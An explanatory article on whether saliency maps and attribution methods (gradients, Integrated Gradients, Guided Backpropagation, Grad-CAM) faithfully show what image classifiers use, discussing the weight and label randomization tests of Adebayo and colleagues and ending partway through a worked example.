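# Do saliency maps and effective receptive fields show what a network uses? Tests of attribution methods

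## What saliency maps and receptive fields are supposed to show

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a value that a neural network computed, most often the network's score for one label. The map is displayed as an image, usually with bright colors marking the pixels with high scores. The methods for computing these pixel scores are called attribution methods, and researchers have published dozens of them since the early 2010s. Engineers use the maps to debug image classifiers and to look for bias in training data. Researchers also apply the same methods to single neurons inside a network to learn which part of an image makes a neuron respond.

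In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) fed a photograph of a junco, a small North American songbird, to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. They then computed maps for the photograph with several attribution methods. The bird's outline is easy to make out in some of these maps, and a viewer will conclude that the network recognized the junco from the bird itself and not from the branch behind it. That conclusion is right only if the network used the bright pixels, and "used" can mean at least four things.

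### Four meanings of "use"

The output may be sensitive to a pixel, meaning that a small change in the pixel's brightness changes the score for "junco" a lot. The pixel may also account for a large share of the score when the score is divided among all the pixels. In a more practical sense, the pixel matters if painting it gray changes the score. Finally, the network may rely on whatever the pixel depicts, such as a pale bill, across many images, so that it would tend to miss juncos whose bills are out of view.

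Even in a linear function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output can be more sensitive to one input while the other contributes more to the total. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) let f forecast an investor's capital in ten years. Here x₁ is $100,000 in a bond and x₂ is $1,000 in a startup, with w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 10. The forecast is 1.05 × 100,000 + 10 × 1,000 = $115,000. One more dollar in the startup adds $10 and one more dollar in the bond adds $1.05, so the forecast is almost ten times as sensitive to the startup. Yet $105,000 of the total comes from the bond and only $10,000 from the startup. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives, w₁ and w₂, measure how much another dollar in each investment would add, while the products, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, measure how much each investment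 contributes to the total.

In this example, setting the bond to zero lowers the forecast by exactly $105,000, which is the bond's share. The two amounts match because the forecast is a linear function. Image classifiers are not linear, so the effect of removing an input can differ from its share.

The field's terminology adds to the confusion. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes reserving "sensitivity" for the derivative and "saliency" for the contribution to the prediction. Under that usage, the best-known saliency maps would not count as saliency maps, because they show derivatives.

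### The standard attribution methods

Most of the methods were developed for convolutional networks. These networks are stacks of layers. In each layer, small grids of learned weights, called filters, slide across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods generally explain the logit. The probability is a worse target because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman observed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

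The same paper computed gradient maps for a deep ImageNet classifier. If S(x) is the logit of the chosen class for image x, backpropagation, which also supplies derivatives during training, gives ∂S/∂xᵢ for every pixel value xᵢ in a single backward pass. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three color channels. By definition, this measures saliency in the sensitivity sense for infinitesimal changes around the given image.

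The gradient can be badly misleading about any change larger than an infinitesimal one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is therefore 0, even though the output depends only on x. This is called saturation. When a network classifies an image as a junco with near-certainty, the gradient may be small for the features that led to that classification.

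Gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the derivative for a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that people can't tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this n times and averages the maps: (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), where M is the map from any gradient-based method. When M is the plain gradient, the result is still meant to show sensitivity, but averaged over a neighborhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues chose noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples, judging both by eye.

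Smilkov and colleagues discuss whether to display a signed map, which keeps positive and negative scores apart, or an absolute map, which shows only their size. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. Either can occur in ImageNet photographs, so absolute maps gave clearer pictures there. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign carries information about the class.

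Several methods are designed to compute shares instead. The simplest, gradient times input, scores pixel i as xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In the linear example this gives $105,000 and $10,000. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores 0, even when the classifier correctly finds the ball. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation in the one-input network above, because the input is 2 and the gradient is 0, which gives a score of 0.

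Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, often a black image. The image fades in from the baseline along a straight line, and the score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

the pixel's distance from the baseline times its average gradient on the way. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. For the saturated network the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. This is an instance of completeness: the scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′). The blind spot remains, however, because a pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero whatever the network does with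 it.

Sundararajan and colleagues supported Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties that any division of the output among the inputs should have, and argued that these single it out within a family of path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new characterizations. Each of these singles out Integrated Gradients, but only for someone who accepts its axioms.

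Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output as the total "relevance" and pass it back layer by layer. Unit k passes to its input i the amount Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕaₕwₕₖ, where Rₖ is the relevance of k, a stands for activations and w for weights. If k has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2, so the total is conserved. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone does not determine a unique division, since many rules conserve the total, including one that gives every pixel the same sign as the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

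DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation change how signals pass backward through ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to project one activation back to the pixels. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) modified it into Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. DeconvNet instead lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, and Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. For example, a signal of −2 arriving at an active ReLU continues as −2 under ordinary backpropagation but stops under the other two rules. A signal of +2 arriving at an inactive ReLU passes only in DeconvNet.

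The pictures are crisp, but it is hard to say what they measure. Springenberg and colleagues themselves note that neither rule computes a true gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) classifies both as "signal methods", which aim to isolate the input pattern that excited a neuron. This is not one of the four meanings of use. The closest is sensitivity, but both rules leave out negative influences, which may well be part of why the network output "junco".

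*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It averages the gradient ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions of channel Aᵏ to get one weight αₖ per channel, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then stretches over the image. Multiplying activation by gradient is like multiplying input by gradient, but at a later layer, and the result resembles a share of the logit. The scores do not add up to the logit, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients and the final ReLU discards evidence against the class. Guided Grad-CAM adds the fine detail of the Guided Backpropagation map by multiplying it with the stretched grid, pixel by pixel.

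Occlusion removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the top label to "tennis ball". The score is the measured difference S(x) − S(x with the patch covered), so it requires no gradients. But the result depends on the patch. When Ancona and colleagues varied its size, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. Occlusion is also slow because the network must run once for every position.

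None of these methods is meant to show what a network relies on, because each map concerns a single image, but maps can still suggest it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from a search engine, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and 78% of the doctor images showed men while 93% of the nurse images showed women. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%, whereas the first network had scored 82% at test time. This evidence makes a good case that the first network relied on gender, which the maps alone could not have done, however many there were.

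### Maps for units inside the network

These definitions also apply when S is not a logit. Selvaraju and colleagues note that any differentiable activation will work, and Zeiler and Fergus, as well as Springenberg and colleagues, designed their methods for neurons in the middle of the network. If S is the activation of one unit, the map shows the image region that drove that unit, so it is a receptive field map for that one image.

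A channel's map shows what activates that channel, which can differ from what affects the class score. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test images, a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The channel's map, though accurate for the channel, would have been wrong as an explanation of the label.

A network's architecture limits which pixels these maps can highlight. The theoretical receptive field of a unit contains every input pixel that could influence it through the network's connections. In a convolutional network, one can calculate it by hand. A unit behind one 3 × 3 filter depends on 3 × 3 pixels, and a second such layer widens this to 5 × 5. If a layer moves its filter two steps at a time, each later layer widens the field by twice as much as it otherwise would. In All-CNN-C, a network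 that Springenberg and colleagues built for images of 32 × 32 pixels, the field's width is 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 27 pixels after the seven successive layers with 3 × 3 filters. Units in the last of these layers can therefore depend on 27 × 27 pixels, which is most of the image. A standard vision transformer, the other main architecture for images, divides the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to let every patch draw on all the others in each layer. After one such layer, the theoretical receptive field covers the whole image and so excludes no pixels.

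Even when a unit's receptive field excludes part of an image, it may include pixels that have almost no influence on the unit. Researchers therefore also study the effective receptive field, the smaller region with most of the influence, and its instance-specific version (iERF), which scores the pixels of a single image.

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Testing an attribution method would be simple if someone had the right map for the junco. Nobody does, partly because networks are complicated, but the right attribution can be unclear even for a simple function. One example is min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), which gives an output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to compare their method with Shapley–Shubik, a cost-sharing rule from economics that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders. Sensitivity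 and removal are just as easy to calculate for this function.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | ½ | ½ |
| Removing one input | 1 | 1 |

Attribution methods disagree even on a function as simple as the minimum of two inputs. Integrated Gradients credits the smaller input because it sets the minimum, while Shapley–Shubik splits the credit because both inputs must be present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these divisions to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Removal credits each input with the whole output, so the credits add up to twice the output.

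The problem is worse for images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many maps fit a single output, because every pixel has its own unknown score. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown scores, and completeness supplies only one equation. A stricter requirement is that the scores also predict what happens when any group of pixels is removed. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and single-pixel occlusion all fail this requirement unless the network behaves linearly, since one number per pixel cannot represent how pixels act together.

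Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from such cases that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two maps is correct, since each is correct under its own assumptions. They also warn against reading a map as a causal claim, because most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, support such claims only under further assumptions. This is fair, but it excuses users too easily. A gradient map correctly describes derivatives, but the person looking at the junco map does not read it that way. Whether the network would still answer "junco" with the bird painted over is a question with a definite answer.

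The property worth testing is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the network computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and what a person expects to see, because a good classifier often does attend to the object. Ancona and colleagues warn that people judge maps by their own expectations and so undervalue methods that may reflect the network more closely. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that the scattered pixels in their noisy gradient maps might be an artifact, or the network might really depend on them. If the network does depend on them, smoothing makes the map look better but less faithful. They still judged SmoothGrad by its visual coherence because they had no ground truth.

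Bounding boxes drawn by people do not show what a network used. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. A score based on the box around the butterfly would count this as an error, though the leaf may well have helped the classifier. They argue that, in general, a strange map can come from a network that behaves strangely or from a bad method, and that looking at the map does not reveal which.

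Selvaraju and colleagues had no ground truth for what the network used, so they compared attribution maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They took the higher correlations as evidence of greater faithfulness. The ranking may be informative, but all three correlations are weak, and occlusion is itself an attribution method that defines "use" differently.

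That leaves indirect tests, which check whether a map meets a condition that any faithful map must meet. For example, an explanation of what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues check this condition, which doesn't require knowing the correct map.

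## The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues

For every attribution method, some changes to a network don't affect the map. If an engineer adds 5 to the "junco" logit for every image, the gradient map stays the same, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its derivative. Adebayo and colleagues use "invariance" for any change to the network or its data that leaves the map the same. The added constant is harmless, since it doesn't affect which pixels the network uses. But a map that stayed the same whatever the weights were would be useless for finding a fault in them.

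The tests follow from this observation. An experimenter makes a change that ought to alter the explanation, computes the map again with the same method and compares only these two maps. If the map stays the same, the method is unsuitable for any task in which the change matters. Adebayo and colleagues tried two drastic changes. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, which destroys what there was to learn.

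### Randomizing the weights

Training a network adjusts its weights, so the weights hold whatever it has learned. The parameter randomization test compares a network's map before and after randomizing its weights. In the investment example, the gradient map is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the map and the gradient passes by definition. The outcome is harder to predict in a deep network, and Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in three forms.

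The crudest form randomizes all the weights at once, which leaves an untrained network with the same architecture. Cascading randomization reaches the same end point in steps:

1. Compute the trained network's map for an image.
2. Randomize the last layer, which outputs the logits, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, leaving the last one random, and compute another map.
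4. Continue down to the first layer, comparing each new map with the original.

The remaining form randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. This isolates how much the map depends on each layer.

The first step of the cascade randomizes the last layer. This makes the class scores arbitrary, although the layers below still respond to bills, feathers and branches as before. The last layer's learned weights had tied those features to "junco" rather than another label, so a map that doesn't change at this step can't show why the network scored one label above another.

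Adebayo and colleagues used a publicly available Inception v3 whose five highest-scoring labels include the right one for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. They randomized it in 17 steps, starting with the logit layer, then eleven "Inception blocks", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side, and then five ordinary convolutional layers. At each step they replaced the filter weights, biases and normalization variables. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

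They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), both sets of small grayscale images. One had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 units. The other was a multilayer perceptron with layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. A multilayer perceptron has no convolutions, and each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly, and the perceptron 98.7%. With these networks, they could check whether a result depends on the size of Inception v3 or on convolution.

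### Measuring how similar two maps are

The researchers judged the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had chosen this measure in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, because people use a map mainly to see which parts of the input rank highest. They averaged it over 200 test images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten varied classes, including banjo and scuba diving.

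In the main study, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation once for absolute maps and once for signed maps, and the two results can be opposite. If randomization flipped the sign of every score and changed nothing else, the correlation would be 1 between the absolute maps and −1 between the signed maps.

The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images window by window, with windows 5 pixels wide in this study. It is high when the windows match in brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth measure compares histograms of gradients, which here means changes in brightness between neighboring pixels of the map, not the network's derivatives. It divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records the directions of the edges in each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used the last two measures only for ImageNet,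 because both suit natural photographs better than digits on an empty background.

To get a baseline for low similarity, they compared maps for 50 ImageNet images against pure noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures for gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps. A value well above zero therefore means that two maps share something, but the similarity may come from the photograph they were both made from rather than from the network.

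Adebayo and colleagues set no cutoff below which a method passes. They also scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing, which hides changes in the overall size of the scores. Integrated Gradients loses its completeness property when scaled this way. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't affect how people see the maps.

### Results of the weight test

The team tested eight kinds of map: gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad versions of both the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

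Gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed when the weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. But for Grad-CAM, not every similarity measure matches visual inspection. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve is among the highest, along with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. An analyst using only SSIM would have grouped Grad-CAM with them. Its curve may be high because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so most of the small windows that SSIM compares contain little pattern that could differ.

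With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the junco remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation of the absolute maps, SSIM and the histogram measure all stayed high. However, the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The same pixels still stood out, but the maps no longer showed which of them counted for the label and which against it.

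A two-pixel example shows how this can happen with gradient times input. One pixel has the value 0.9 and the other 0.01. If the trained network's gradients are 2 and −3, the scores are 1.8 and −0.03. If the randomized network's gradients are −1 and 2, the scores are −0.9 and 0.02. Both signs have flipped, yet the first pixel is far brighter in both absolute maps because its value is much larger. To check this explanation, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by random vectors instead of gradients, and the products still resembled one another. Gradients often look like noise, and when they do, the map may show little more than the input.

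On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all follow the same curve. By that measure, Integrated Gradients is as sensitive to the weights as the gradient, which passed. However, its map can mislead someone who takes the recognizable bird as evidence of what the network learned, especially if the map shows absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues changed their verdict on the plain gradient. In the workshop paper, they reported that its rank correlation dropped at first and then stayed remarkably steady while they randomized the middle of Inception v3. They concluded that networks with random and with learned weights produce similar explanations. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised concerns about that paper. Adebayo and colleagues responded to those concerns in the main study,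 which replaced the workshop paper, and counted the gradient as sensitive. Because there is no cutoff for how far the correlation must fall, a partial drop can be read either way.

### The corrected result for Guided Backpropagation

The conference version's most striking claim was that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps "show no change regardless of model degradation". According to the paper, this held for every architecture and dataset tested. One illustration used a bone X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages. The Guided Backpropagation map from an Inception v4 network trained on such images was almost indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights.

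Part of this claim was wrong. Before publication, a reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. A Guided Grad-CAM map should be the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, but in the top left corner of the junco image it was nonzero where the Grad-CAM map was zero.

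Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later repeated the cascade with their own code and got different Guided Backpropagation maps. They traced the difference to a bug in the original code that kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical as the cascade randomized the early layers.

Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction with their code. They write that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers distorts the maps. Even when every weight is random, the map still looks a lot like the input image. They consider the paper's overall findings unchanged.

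That is mostly right. Sixt and colleagues also found that the Guided Backpropagation map stays identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 is random. This finding matters most for explaining a label. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness in a practical setting, where the random weights represent a software bug that accidentally resets part of a trained network. A group of methods with modified backward rules could not reveal such a bug in the higher layers. Still, "hardly depends on the later layers" is a weaker statement than "no change", and it is the better one to use when citing the 2018 paper. The X-ray example also deserves some caution because it concerns a fully random network, the case in which the correction reports a distortion for Inception v3.

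### Repeating the test on medical images

Researchers in medical imaging soon applied the weight test to their own classifiers, and their results did not fully match the original ones. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports a cascade on an Inception v3. Before randomization, the network's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM maps deteriorated strongly as the layers became random, but maps from gradients, SmoothGrad, smoothed Integrated Gradients and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, hardly deteriorated. The measures were rank correlation and the overlap between the map and a box around the abnormality.

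*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) adds the cutoff that the original test lacked. For each method, the researchers calculated the average SSIM of 50 randomly chosen pairs of maps from the test images. A method passes if randomizing the network makes its maps less similar to the originals than that average. This is a sensible standard because a map that no longer depends on the trained network should resemble the original no more than another patient's map does. On chest X-rays with pneumonia and with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the methods that passed after full randomization included Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

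Guided Backpropagation's pass fits the correction, although it appears to contradict the 2018 paper. Full randomization includes the lower layers, which are the ones that affect this method's maps. This form of the test can't detect that a method ignores the last layer, which is a good reason to run the cascade and look at its early steps.

The gradient's failure is harder to reconcile with its pass in 2018. The images and the measures differed, and either may be responsible, so whether the gradient's maps count as sensitive to the weights seems to depend on the data and the measure. The evidence for Grad-CAM is more consistent, since its maps changed in all three studies, at least to the eye or on each study's main measure.

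### Randomizing the labels

In the data randomization test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2, and trains a second network with the same architecture on the shuffled data. The labels no longer have anything to do with the images, so the network can only memorize which label goes with which picture.

Large networks can do this. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. On new images it did no better than random guessing, or about one in ten correct for ten classes. They computed maps of the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with the convolutional network and the multilayer perceptron, but not on ImageNet.

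If a map explains how a network connects images with their correct labels, it should look different for a network that never learned the connection. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same with random diagnoses as with the correct ones, it does not explain the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

| Method | Map for the network trained on shuffled labels |
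|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without SmoothGrad | Substantially different |
| Grad-CAM | Different, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided Backpropagation | Visibly different, but still positive over most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Many signs different, but the digit's shape still clear |

All the maps changed to some degree, so this test distinguishes the methods less clearly than the weight test does. But the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still covers the parts of the image that a viewer would expect to matter, even though the network can't recognize a 0. Adebayo and colleagues think that an analyst could also mistake such a network's Integrated Gradients or gradient times input map for a legitimate explanation.

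MNIST exaggerates the effect for the last two methods. With a black baseline, both assign zero to the black background pixels, so they can highlight only the digit's strokes, whatever the network has learned. The researchers saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST, but most natural photographs have no such empty background.

There is also some doubt about what map a network trained on shuffled labels should produce. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image, in which case a faithful map would not have to change much. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference. The weight test is less open to this doubt, because a network with random weights has learned nothing.

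### The comparison with an edge detector

A classical edge detector marks places where brightness changes abruptly, such as the border between a bird and the sky. It uses no neural network or training data, so its output stays the same under both randomization tests and can't explain any network.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector with the saliency maps of Inception v3 for three photographs: the junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier. The edge images look strikingly like some of the maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps by SSIM and were also the least sensitive to randomization. The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps of the edges alone looked much like the maps of the full photograph.

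The edge images can even mark features that seem relevant to the label, such as the outline of the junco's head. A viewer who already believes that the network recognizes juncos by their heads will take this as confirmation, although the edge image contains no information about the network. The example shows that a map can be plausible without being faithful, and it is a stronger argument against judging maps by eye than any of the correlation curves.

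The resemblance alone does not prove a map is wrong. Image classifiers do process edges and shapes, as another of the paper's reviewers noted, so a faithful map may well show some of them. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its maps both look like edge images and stay much the same when the higher layers no longer contain anything learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also built a small network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU, and sums the results. Its Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps all look like edge images, which suggests that convolution alone can produce such maps without training.

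### What a pass or a failure means

Failing a test rules a method out for some tasks. Maps that don't depend on the weights are unsuitable for debugging a network or describing what it has learned, and maps that don't depend on the labels can't explain how the images relate to the labels. The higher layers of a classifier turn features into a decision, so a method whose maps don't depend on those layers can't properly explain the decision, even if the maps reflect the lower layers well.

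The method may still be useful for other purposes. Adebayo and colleagues observe that a map which doesn't depend on the weights can depend on the architecture, and that the architecture matters more than one might think. In the workshop paper, they note that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a classifier on the features that a random convolutional network computes from MNIST digits, and that it reached an error rate of only 2%. An untrained network thus preserves much of an image's structure. A map that reflects this structure could help someone who studies architectures or wants to outline objects, but they could learn nothing from it about a particular trained network.

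Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and color the pixels with the output. Its map would change completely whenever a single weight changed, so it would pass both tests, yet it would contain no information about which pixels the network used. One of the 2018 reviewers called sensitivity to the weights a necessary condition for faithfulness, and another wrote that the tests can identify only bad explanations, not good ones.

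A method can pass the label test and still produce maps that don't reveal wrong labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels for a network that tells birds from dogs. For individual training images, they compared the maps from a network trained on the correct label and a network trained on the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for all the methods they tested, including the gradient, which had changed substantially when all the labels were random. An engineer would therefore not find the mislabeled images by looking at the maps, though the maps may not be at fault, since a modest number of wrong labels may leave most of what a network computes intact.

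Researchers still use the tests, and some still conclude too much from a pass. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, from February 2026, reports that the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps fell during cascading randomization of three classifiers, and concludes that the heatmaps give "reliable" insights. The falling SSIM supports only the claim that the maps depend on the networks' weights. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, from October 2026, treats the weight test only as the minimum requirement for a method to be measuring the model at all. The researchers also altered the highlighted pixels and recorded the effect on the output.

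A September 2026 study of cattle diseases, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, adds two reference points for interpreting the similarity values. The study trained 25 final layers on top of each pretrained network and computed one map from each half of them. The correlation between the two maps gives a ceiling, the highest agreement one could reasonably expect. The correlation with the map of a different image of the same class gives a floor. If the correlation after randomization stays near the ceiling, the map does not depend on the network, and if it drops to the floor, the map has lost everything specific to that image and network. These reference points show how far a correlation of, say, 0.4 is from either extreme, which the original curves do not.

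Adebayo and colleagues list the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing and Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing, but they describe the paper as a step toward more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Their caution is warranted because nearly all the methods they compared derive from the gradient, the label test covered only small images, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) have since argued that the choice of tasks confounded the results. The finding about the higher layers has held up best because, for several of the modified backward rules, it also follows from their mathematics.

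## Why some maps hardly depend on the network's weights

If a map still shows a bird after the network's weights are randomized, the bird must come from the photograph, because random weights contain no information about birds. For small networks, one can calculate by hand how the photograph passes through the network and back into the map.

### Edges from a single random filter

The one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues built, which sums the ReLU outputs of a random 3 × 3 filter, is simple enough to differentiate directly. Let w(k, l) be the weight with which a pixel enters the filter response k rows below it and l columns to its right, where k and l are −1, 0 or 1. A pixel affects only the nine responses around it, and each of these counts only if its ReLU is active. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is therefore

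Σₖ Σₗ w(k, l) · a(i + k, j + l),

where a is 1 at positions with an active ReLU and 0 elsewhere. The pixel's own brightness does not appear in the formula. Two pixels surrounded by the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs have exactly the same gradient, however bright or dark they are.

In a patch with a vertical edge, where the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, all rows are alike, so only the column totals of the filter matter. If the random weights add up to −2, 1 and 2 for l = −1, 0 and 1, each response is −2 times the right neighbor, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the left neighbor.

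| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU active | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 on both the dark and the bright side except near the edge, because the edge switches off two columns of ReLUs. Reversing the sign of every weight gives gradients of 0, −2, −3, 1, 2 and 0, so the edge again stands out from a uniform background. Some filters show no edge. For example, if every weight is positive, all the ReLUs stay active and the gradient is the same everywhere.

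Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in networks with several convolutional layers. In deeper networks, other effects can hide the edges, which is one reason the plain gradient does better in the weight test than you would expect from this example.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

The photograph enters a gradient times input map more directly, because the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph. Below, x is a row of eight pixels from a handwritten digit, with a white stroke in the middle, and u and v are two unrelated random vectors that stand in for the gradients before and after randomization.

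| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| v | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
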